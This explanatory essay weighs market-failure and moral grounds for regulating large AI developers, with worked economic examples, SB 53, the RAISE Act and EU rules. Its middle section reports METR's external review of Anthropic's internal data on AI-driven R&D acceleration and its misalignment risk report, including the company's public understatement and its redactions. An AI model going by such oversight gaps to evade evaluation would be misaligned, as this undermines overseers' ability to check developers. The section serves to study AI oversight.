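# Market failure and moral reasons as grounds for regulating large AI developers

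## What is a market failure, and how does it differ from a moral reason to regulate?

Large AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A government can give two broad kinds of reason for regulating them. The economic reason is that the market for AI works badly even for the people who buy and sell in it, which economists call market failure. The moral reason is that some of what the companies do is wrong, and would be wrong even if the market worked perfectly. The same rule can often rest on either reason, but the choice matters because it determines what a legislature has to prove and which remedy fits. On one common view, it also affects how long the rule will last.

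### Efficiency in a single trade

Economists usually judge markets by Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

Suppose Mara runs an AI model on her own computers, and a month of access costs her $10 to provide. Tom, a bookkeeper, would pay up to $50 for that month. If they never trade, the outcome is inefficient, because at a price of $30 each of them would be $20 better off and nobody would lose. Once they have traded, no further change could help one of them without hurting the other. For example, a lower price would help Tom at Mara's expense.

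Any price between $10 and $50 passes this test. At $11 Tom gets nearly all of the $40 gain, at $49 Mara does, and Pareto's standard gives no basis for choosing between the two. It also gives no basis for choosing who owns what at the start. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient, because any gift to the others would leave the owner with less.

### When free exchange is enough

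The first welfare theorem extends this from one trade to a whole economy. Under certain conditions, whatever outcome a competitive market settles on is Pareto efficient, although nobody planned it. Four of the conditions matter for AI:

- Competition: no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price.
- Full information: everybody knows what they are buying and selling.
- No effects on outsiders: the costs and benefits of a deal fall on the people who make it.
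- Given preferences: people bring their wants to the market, and the seller does not shape them.

The proof starts by supposing that a different arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, that person could not have afforded what the new arrangement gives them, or they would have bought it already. What everybody else gets must cost at least what they spent, since otherwise they could have done just as well and had money left over for something more. In total, then, the new arrangement costs more than the whole economy's income. But firms seeking profit at those prices already produce the most valuable output they can, so the economy cannot produce what the new arrangement requires.

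The argument depends on each condition. "They would have bought it already" is true only of people who know what is on offer and what it does. Firms produce the most valuable output only if none of them can gain by holding some back to push the price up. If Tom's purchase can hurt a neighbour, we can't work out how well off each person is by adding up what each of them bought. And we can call a person "better off" only if they have one stable ranking of what they want.

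### One failure for each broken condition

A market failure occurs when free exchange does not reach a Pareto efficient outcome. Each main kind occurs when one condition for such an outcome is not met, and Mara and Tom can illustrate all of them.

Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above the cost of one more unit without losing its customers. Say Mara is the only seller, and a second customer, Uma, would pay up to $25. If Mara must charge everyone the same price, she makes $30 by selling to both customers at $25 and $40 by selling only to Tom at $50, so she charges $50. Uma then goes without a service that is worth $25 to her and costs $10 to provide, and the inefficiency is the $15 of lost value. Tom's high price isn't part of the inefficiency because it only moves money from him to Mara. With rival sellers, the price would fall towards $10 and both customers would buy.

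An information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows something relevant to it that the other side cannot readily check. Suppose the assistant makes errors in Tom's accounts that he cannot spot, and Mara knows that a month of the assistant is really worth $5 to him. He pays $30 and ends up $25 worse off, while she gains $20. The trade has used $10 of resources to make $5 of value. Both would have done better if Tom had given her $22 and taken nothing in return.

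An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the transaction. If Tom uses the assistant to send out automated payment demands, and Vic spends $45 worth of time weeding out the false ones, then Tom and Mara share a gain of $40 and ignore a loss of $45. Vic could in principle pay them to stop. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* accepts that such bargains can work where rights are clear and negotiation is cheap, but those conditions rarely hold, least of all when the harm is spread over many people. Public goods, such as published research on making AI models safe, raise a related problem. One person can use them without using them up, and others cannot easily be excluded. A seller who cannot charge the users will supply too little.

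Manipulation breaks the condition on preferences. It influences people by exploiting their errors or weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons or better options. On a quiet afternoon, Tom might think a chatbot to talk to is worth $5 a month. The chatbot then times its messages for his worst evenings, and he comes to pay $50. If the service costs $10 a month to provide, it creates $40 of value measured by what he wants in the evening, but destroys $5 measured by what he wants in the afternoon. The theorem provides no way to decide which measure to use.

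Manipulation, the last of these failures, has the weakest official standing. EPA (2010), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for its economists, takes three categories from Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to agencies for analysing proposed rules: externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. Brookings lists the same three plus the overuse of shared resources such as fisheries. Neither list includes manipulation, and Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, is wary of adding anything like it. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wants evidence that people behave irrationally in the specific situation, and fail to learn, before a regulator overrides their choices.

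Identifying the failure correctly is useful because, as EPA points out, the failure often suggests the remedy. In Brookings' examples, the US government uses antitrust suits to counter market power, such as the one that stopped the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons from merging in 2024. It has experts approve drugs before sale because patients lack knowledge about medicines, and it addressed acid rain by capping emissions and creating a market in permits.

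No real market strictly meets all the conditions. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that markets with imperfect information are in general inefficient, even by a standard that allows for the missing information. Nearly every market therefore fails in the textbook sense, so a market failure is a reason to consider a rule but isn't enough to justify one.

The idea of market failure is much older than the term. *Market Failure in Context* (Marciano and Medema, 2015) traces worries about unchecked self-interest back to Plato and Aristotle, but credits the term to Francis Bator, an MIT economist, and reports only a few earlier uses, all outside economics. *The Anatomy of Market Failure* (Bator, 1958) used the term for cases in which prices, even in an idealised market, fail to sustain worthwhile activities or stop harmful ones, as measured by Pareto efficiency.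 Bator sorted failures into three types: resources that nobody can properly own or charge for, production whose increasing returns lead to monopoly, and public goods. Economists later added failures that stem from what buyers know.

Marciano and Medema also describe a looser usage, in which a market fails whenever its results fall short of society's best interests, however one defines those. Mass unemployment or a lopsided distribution of wealth then counts as a market failure. This usage can cover almost any moral complaint, so distinguishing market failures from moral reasons to regulate requires Bator's narrow sense of the term.

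### Which developers, and why size matters

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, contains the closest thing to a legal definition of a large AI developer. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also has annual gross revenues above $500 million. Affiliates' revenues count towards that figure, potentially including those of major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

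Legislators added the revenue test to protect small companies. A California State Assembly committee first set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and a later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. A rule that costs $1 million a year to comply with would take 0.2% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 20% from one earning $5 million.

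Size also matters to the economic argument in other ways. Only a seller that is large relative to its market can breach the competition condition. California's test is a rough proxy for this, since a company can earn $500 million and still face rivals who would take its customers if it raised its price. Information problems don't depend on size in the same way, because a two-person startup can mislead its buyers as thoroughly as Google can. But a hidden flaw in a large developer's model reaches millions of users at once, along with the customers of every other business that builds on the model. Sceptics of AI regulation often demand proof that a problem is severe or systemic. *Rules for Robots*, Broughel's paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes this demand and does not accept a few anecdotes as proof. With a large developer, a single design decision may be enough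 to make a problem systemic.

### Reasons that do not depend on efficiency

A moral justification for regulation appeals to rights, dignity, fairness or freedom from domination rather than to efficiency. It can apply even when both parties to a deal were fully informed, agreed to it and were satisfied with the result. Proponents disagree about what makes the conduct wrong. Some say it violates a right, others that it takes unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and others that it puts one person under another's unchecked power. They agree that a gain to both parties does not settle the matter. US practice allows for such reasons. The White House's 2003 draft of Circular A-4 named distributional fairness, privacy and personal freedom as needs that might support a rule, and *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of questions and answers for federal agencies, states that the need for a regulation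 can be something other than a market failure.

An AI companion app can raise both a market failure and a moral reason to regulate. Suppose a company sells a chatbot friend for $20 a month and advertises it as a cure for loneliness. It has tuned the chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, and its own data show that heavy users see less of their friends after six months. One critic objects that the company misled its users, who paid for relief from loneliness and got a product that makes it worse. Another objects that profiting from people's loneliness is wrong, and would be wrong even if every user knew exactly how the app worked.

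Suppose a law makes the company state the facts plainly at sign-up and at every renewal. Of 1,000 subscribers, 600 cancel and 400 stay. The first critic thinks the law has solved the problem, because the 600 had been paying for something they did not want and the 400 are now ordinary customers who like the product. The second critic is mainly concerned about those 400, and thinks the law has not helped them. This critic would want limits on the product's design, or on selling it to people in that state at all.

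The two critics also need different evidence. The first has to show that users held false beliefs and would have chosen otherwise without them, which surveys and experiments can test. The second has to defend a moral premise, which a survey of users cannot establish. Lying to customers is both morally wrong and a source of inefficiency, so both critics can condemn the advertising. The first might also argue that months of well-timed messages produced the wish of the 400 to stay. Whether that is still a market-failure argument or already a moral one depends on how far manipulation can be explained without moral premises.

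### The durability argument

Some people who could accept either kind of reason prefer the economic one on strategic grounds. They expect rules built on it to survive longer, through court challenges, changes of government and changes in the facts. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. People disagree about morals, including about which business conduct is wrong.
2. Nearly everybody accepts that markets should serve the people who take part in them.
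3. Rules that rest on shared premises are harder to overturn than rules that rest on disputed ones.
4. So market failure is safer ground for regulation than moral judgement.

Each premise has defenders. Kuziemski (2020) defends the first in *False Promise of Ethical AI*, calling the idea that a consensus on values around AI already exists a false assumption and warning that acting on that assumption shuts down political argument that ought to happen.

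Support for the second comes from people who agree on little else about regulation. The *Economic Report of the President* (2009), from George W. Bush's White House, combines general confidence in free markets with the view that intervention can raise efficiency where investors know too little or a producer pays nothing for its pollution. The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on AI development, but still supports regulation to correct demonstrated market failures, provided the benefits exceed the costs. Broughel would test AI proposals against "well agreed-upon principles of regulation" rather than abstract values, and the first step is to demonstrate a market failure or a failure of government. Williamson (2020), in *Ethics for AI*, prefers correcting market imperfections to writing special ethical rules for AI, partly because rules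 framed as rights leave less room for weighing costs against benefits. All of these writers use market failure mainly to limit regulation. But the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*, an opinion piece for conservative readers, uses the same standard to argue for more rules, on the ground that firms pursuing profit in AI will not reliably protect competition, privacy or transparency.

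The usual evidence for the third premise is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. The order allows federal agencies to issue only rules that are required by law or made necessary by a compelling public need, "such as material failures of private markets". Any president could have canceled it, yet it has stayed in force for more than 30 years with minor amendments, under administrations with very different regulatory goals. Dudley attributes this to the order's economic principles, which both parties could treat as objective. Her claim is about the order and the method of analysis it requires, but the durability argument extends it to the individual rules that agencies and legislatures make.

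## What do AI developers know that their customers and regulators cannot check?

Tom, the bookkeeper whose assistant made errors he could not spot, lost money on a single bad purchase. Information asymmetry can also damage a whole market. Buyers who know they cannot tell good products from bad ones will pay less for all of them, and the sellers of good products may then leave. George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" describes this process using the example of used cars, where a lemon is a car with hidden faults.

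### How a market can unravel

Suppose AI systems range in quality from 0 to 100, with every level equally common. A system of quality q costs its developer q dollars to supply and is worth 1.5q dollars to a buyer. Every sale would create value, $25 on average, so every system would sell if buyers could see quality.

Now suppose buyers know only the range. The average system has a quality of 50 and is worth $75 to them, so they offer $75. Developers whose systems cost more than that withdraw. The remaining systems have an average quality of 37.5 and are worth $56.25, so buyers lower their offer and more developers withdraw. The price falls by a quarter each round, and after ten more rounds it is about $3.

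At any price p, developers offer only systems with quality up to p. The average quality of these systems is p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than the price, so nothing sells at any price. Economists call this adverse selection.

The result depends on how much more buyers value a system than it costs to supply. If a system of quality q were worth 3q dollars to buyers, a price of $100 would bring every system to market, and buyers would pay it because the average system would be worth $150. In this model, all the systems can sell if buyers value them at twice their cost or more.

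### Why AI sells all the same

The market for AI has not collapsed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years. The market may have held up partly because many people value AI at far more than it costs to provide. Buyers can also check much of what they are getting. They can compare prices and find out within an afternoon whether an assistant writes clear letters.

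Safety is harder to judge. Tom can't tell from a year of trouble-free use whether the developer tested for rare but expensive errors, or whether an attacker could trick the assistant into revealing his clients' data. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence qualities" in 1973 for qualities that buyers cannot easily judge even after using a product.

Hidden safety work creates moral hazard, in which one side takes too little care because the other cannot observe it. Suppose Mara, an AI developer, could spend an extra $4 a month per customer on safety testing that would save her customer Tom $12 a month in expected losses. Tom would pay for the testing if he could see it. Since he can't, he pays the same whether or not she does it, and a rival who skips it can undercut her by $4, so no developer does the testing and each customer forgoes a net benefit of $8 a month.

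Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when someone does several tasks and only some can be measured, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. An AI developer earns more by improving capability, which customers notice, than by doing safety work, which they don't, so its sales can grow while safety suffers.

### Why honest developers do not simply disclose everything

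If Mara does test her product, she has an obvious reason to prove it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, this incentive is enough for buyers to learn the quality of every product. For example, ten developers might have safety scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with each point worth a dollar to a buyer. Each can prove its score for free. If all of them stay silent, buyers value each at the average, $55, so the developer with 100 discloses its score. The other nine average 50, so the developer with 90 discloses too. This continues until only the developer with 10 is left, which gains nothing by disclosing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

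According to the unraveling theorem, developers end up disclosing what they know, which benefits buyers. The theorem requires that buyers can verify the claims, that disclosure costs little, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a developer says nothing. All three conditions are doubtful for AI.

If buyers cannot verify scores, any developer can claim a 100, so the claim is worthless. If verifiable disclosure is possible but costs $22 per buyer, the developer with a score of 60 still discloses, because it nets $38 and buyers would value it at only $35, the silent group's average, if it stayed silent. The developer with 50 would net only $28 by disclosing, so it and the four below it, half of all the developers, stay silent, and buyers value each of them at $30.

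Copying by rivals does more damage, because it can keep the best developer from disclosing. Suppose the developer with 100 would lose $70 by revealing methods that others could copy. It stays silent, and so do the developers with 10, 20 and 30, since buyers value the four of them at an average of 40. Buyers can then no longer identify the worst developers by their silence.

Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion from a developer's silence. In laboratory experiments that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people were not sceptical enough about information that others withheld, and those with unfavourable information took advantage of this by not disclosing it.

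### What developers publish

If the theorem applied to AI, the large developers would publish almost everything about their models. Wan and colleagues measured how much they do publish by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which covered how each company built its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

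The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for training data, computing power and the other resources that go into a model. IBM disclosed six items that no other company did. Under the theorem, buyers should assume the worst about companies that don't disclose those items, which should force those companies to follow IBM, but so far they haven't.

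The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 17-point drop in 2025 is not a reliable measure of declining openness because Wan and colleagues rewrote the index that year, keeping only 9 indicators unchanged and making others stricter. A better sign of decline is that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by disclosing that its safeguards are poor.

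### Can buyers trust the test scores?

Capability is easier to judge than safety, but buyers often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A model's score can mislead them if the questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tested for contamination by writing more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, and accuracy tended to fall more for models that could more readily reproduce the old questions. The strongest models showed little sign of contamination.

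Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests whose scores it reports, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a score comes from the model having memorized test material.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck shifted their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the statistical problem arises whenever a developer can test many versions and publish only the best result.

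These studies don't show that capability scores are meaningless. Customers can try a model on their own work, and they will be disappointed if it performs far worse than its scores led them to expect. But there is no similar way to check what happens inside the company before release.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Regulators need to know how quickly the next models are coming, and whether AI is speeding up its own development. Companies hold most of the evidence internally. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times, and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

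METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

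Anthropic knew more about how much AI was speeding up its research than it told the public. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was accelerating this work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

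METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models at the time was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for early warning.

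METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the faster pace, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, and this fear of copying is why the unraveling theorem fails. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but outsiders cannot check it or the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

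Even experts had trouble estimating the pace of AI progress from outside. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. He was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been warning of fast progress for some time. Many others changed their minds only when METR confirmed it, as one would expect if people discount claims they cannot verify.

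Developers share some of the uncertainty, so not all of it is information asymmetry. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it. When a developer doesn't know the answer, requiring it to publish more will help only if someone else can work the answer out.

### Which remedy fits which gap

Mandatory disclosure fits cases where a developer has information but gains by keeping it to itself. If the rule covers every developer, none can stay silent and no company has to disclose first. The rule needs common definitions, so that readers can compare companies, and penalties for false statements. Giving the sensitive parts only to a regulator can reduce the danger of copying. Mowshowitz supports a version of this in which Congress would subpoena everything Anthropic knows about the speed-up.

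Disclosure doesn't help much unless someone can check the claims, and outside audits exist to do that. An auditor needs access to the evidence, enough skill to interpret it, and independence from the company. An experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, shows how much independence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

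METR accepts free use of Anthropic's models but takes no payment from the company. However, Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. In another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic used neither that power nor its right to redact. METR has also criticised the company, finding in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026).

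Certification suits buyers such as Tom, who would not read an audit report but can look for a label. In the lemons example, suppose an inspector certifies only systems of quality 40 or higher. The certified systems have an average quality of 70 and are worth $105 to buyers, so all of them can sell at a price between $100 and $105. Systems below 40 still fail to sell, but the market recovers $21 of the lost $25 in average value. This works only if the inspector can measure quality, which is hard for AI safety. A developer can also change a model after the inspection, so a certificate needs an expiry date or a rule on retesting.

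Some flaws are discovered only after millions of people have used a model, and neither the developer nor an auditor could have reported them earlier. Incident reporting addresses these flaws. It needs a clear definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting it, an agency that can compare reports from different companies, and protection from retaliation for staff who report problems. It works badly for harms that nobody notices or traces back to the model, such as a small error in Tom's accounts.

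### What the laws make developers disclose

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and incident reporting. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent of outsiders' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

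Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it closely follows California's law, but it has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act covers more than catastrophic risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep documentation ready for regulators and give technical information to businesses that build on the model. Providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice details how companies can meet these duties.

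| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Not required | Not required | The European Commission can test models itself, and the code usually calls for outside evaluators |
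| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws do more to address developers' reluctance to disclose than the difficulty of checking what they say. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally consistent with a central estimate just below two. The law also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish if they keep the unredacted version for five years. The Commission's power to test models goes further, but it will achieve little without staff who can use it.

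Neither state law helps Tom much, because he cannot learn from a report on catastrophic risk how often an assistant makes mistakes in a ledger. The EU rules could help him indirectly if the company that makes his accounting software learns about the model's limitations and tells him about them.

### Do reputation, expert buyers and private auditors already close the gap?

Opponents of new rules can reply that markets have long dealt with products whose quality buyers cannot see, without help from regulators. A developer with a good reputation has a lot to lose from a scandal, and large companies can hire experts to test a model before they buy it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, add that audits, insurance, purchasing standards and investors' own checks can reward developers for reducing risk.

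Their argument starts from the fact that uncertainty puts buyers off. They measure the value of an investment to a cautious buyer as its expected return minus a penalty for risk, E(X) − λσ(X), where σ is the standard deviation of the return and λ is how much the buyer dislikes risk. If a company with a λ of 0.5 expects to gain $100,000 from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $60,000, the system is worth $70,000 to it. A trustworthy audit that cut the standard deviation to $20,000 would raise that value to $90,000, so the developer could charge up to $20,000 more and would have good reason to pay for the audit.

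Some evidence suggests that expert buyers get developers to disclose more. In Stanford CRFM's index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing training data and other resources. Four companies are a small sample, but the index may understate the effect because it doesn't count what developers tell large customers in private. Consumers and small firms cannot demand such briefings, and the companies they mostly buy from disclose much less publicly.

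Concern for reputation best deters developers from selling bad products when customers can find out about them. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, and would lose $100 million in future profits if a resulting failure became public. Skipping the test is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Customers notice sloppy answers quickly, so the chance of exposure for those soon exceeds 10%. But if a flaw has only a 2% chance of causing a visible failure, the developer still profits by skipping the test, even if the failure would harm customers severely.

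Private ratings can make exposure more likely. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes one from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Seven experts graded nine companies in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six areas, including transparency. A few months later, METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. The ranking may still have been right, since the other developers could be worse, but readers could not learn from it what Anthropic had left out.

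Private auditing is the strongest argument against new rules, because Anthropic invited METR in without any law requiring it. Chan and Huamani report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, support giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But a developer that volunteers for an audit can also set its limits, and one with more to hide can decline. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Tomei and colleagues, who do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, want standardised disclosures as the foundation for private checks. The index gives little reason to expect developers to agree on these disclosures unprompted.

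## How does false information damage a market?

An AI developer can put false information into a market in two ways. It can make false claims about its own product, such as reporting a test score the model did not achieve. Its product can also spread false content about other things, such as a company's finances or a local restaurant.

False claims about a product are an extreme case of hidden quality, and ordinary consumer law already covers them. In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a robot lawyer without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The victims were DoNotPay's own customers. The order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

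False content is harder to deal with because the paying customer may be satisfied. Suppose a restaurant owner uses Mara's assistant to write 500 fake reviews attacking a rival. The assistant does the job well, and disclosing more to the owner would not prevent the harm. The rival and diners bear the losses, though they took no part in the deal. Diners also learn to trust all reviews less, including honest ones.

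### Why markets supply too little truth

Truthful information is a public good, because readers can pass a fact on for free once somebody has uncovered it. Suppose an investigation into a bank's lending costs a newspaper $80,000 and is worth $1 each to 200,000 people. If all of them visit the newspaper's website and each visit earns 50 cents from advertisers, the newspaper takes in $100,000 and runs the story. If 40% of them would read an AI summary instead, the newspaper would take in only $60,000, so it doesn't investigate, and there is no story for the AI to summarise. The public then loses $120,000, which is the story's $200,000 value minus the cost of the investigation.

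Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, call advertising a "peculiar, but workable" solution to this problem. Newspapers gave readers news and sold their attention to advertisers. Search engines and social media weakened this arrangement by taking much of that attention, and AI can weaken it further by answering readers' questions directly. Correcting a false story is also a public good, so markets supply too few corrections.

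The theory draws on earlier work in finance. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) asked what happens if prices reflect everything that any trader knows. Suppose it costs $1,000 to find out that a share selling at $10 is really worth $12. If the price jumps to $12 as soon as an informed trader starts buying, everybody else learns the news for free and the trader has wasted $1,000. So nobody does the research. But then the price contains no information, and a trader who paid the $1,000 and bought 1,000 shares at $10 would gain $2,000 on the shares, so traders have a reason to do the research again.

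Research can still pay because people also trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash, so a rising price is only an imperfect sign of good news. In Grossman and Stiglitz's main example, the return is more uncertain for traders who rely on the price alone than for traders who do the research. Its variance is larger by a factor of e^(2ac), where c is the cost of the research and a measures dislike of risk. If ac is 0.1, the factor is 1.22. Prices can come close to revealing everything when research is cheap, but as long as it costs anything, they must leave out some information so that traders who do the research can recover its cost.

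An AI assistant that gives away everything reporters discover closes that gap for news. But Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that traders can spend too much on research that lets them learn something slightly before everyone else, since much of their gain is somebody else's loss.

### When lies pay

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model has many small publishers, each of which can produce true stories, false stories or both. They earn money from readers' attention. The result depends on these quantities:

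- ω is the share of readers who can tell true stories from false ones. They ignore the false ones, while everyone else reads both.
- θ is the cost of a false story relative to a true one. At θ = 0.3, inventing a story costs 30% as much as reporting one.
- vI and vU measure how much attention new stories attract from informed and uninformed readers.
- λ is the share of attention that AI and other intermediaries divert from publishers.

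In a market where every story is true, a publisher can gain by inventing one if it costs little enough. If both groups value news equally and ω = 0.6, a true story attracts everybody, but an invented one attracts only the 40% who can't tell it is false, so it earns 40% as much. Inventing a story pays if it costs less than 40% as much as a true one, so the threshold is θ = 0.4.

In general, the market stays free of lies if

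[ωvI / ((1 − ω)vU)] × [θ / (1 − θ)] > 1.

If the two groups value news equally (vI = vU) and ω = 0.6, the first bracket is 1.5. At θ = 0.5, the second bracket is 1, so the product is 1.5 and truth prevails. If AI cuts θ to 0.3, the product falls to 0.64, below the threshold of 1, and lies enter the market. With equal valuations, the condition for truth to prevail simplifies to ω + θ > 1. Truth can therefore prevail even when lies are cheap to produce, if enough readers can spot them.

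Some true reporting survives after lies enter the market, because informed readers give more attention to each true story as true stories become scarcer, which makes reporting worthwhile again. The false share of new content settles at 1 minus the product above raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), where σ, between 0 and 1, describes how readers' total attention grows with the amount of content. With a lower σ, attention levels off sooner. The table uses σ = 0.5 and a cost that rises with the square of output (ε = 2 in the model's notation).

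| Relative cost of a lie (θ) | Product in the condition | False share of new content | True content, compared with a market without lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 59% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 86% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 97% | 28% |

At θ = 0.3, publishers produce 72% more content in total than they would without lies, but 29% less true content. Readers could easily mistake the larger total for a better supply of news.

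Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are fairly sure that AI lowers θ, because it can make up a plausible article for almost nothing but cannot yet do most of the work of an investigation. If AI helped reporters just as much, θ would not change. They are less certain about ω, since AI can help people detect lies as well as disguise them. They presume that AI now does more to disguise lies than to detect them, partly because few readers check everything they read.

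### When readers stop visiting

Diversion damages a market in a different way, by affecting how much anyone produces. Its measure, λ, does not appear in the condition for a market without lies, because an intermediary that takes readers away from true stories also takes them away from false ones.

In a market without lies, the output of true news is proportional to (1 − λ) raised to the power 1/(ε − σ), where 1 − λ is the attention that reaches publishers. With ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.6 halves that attention, from 0.8 to 0.4, and true news falls to 0.5^(2/3), or about 63%, of its former level. It falls by less than half because publishers drop the stories that cost the most to add, and each remaining story gets more attention.

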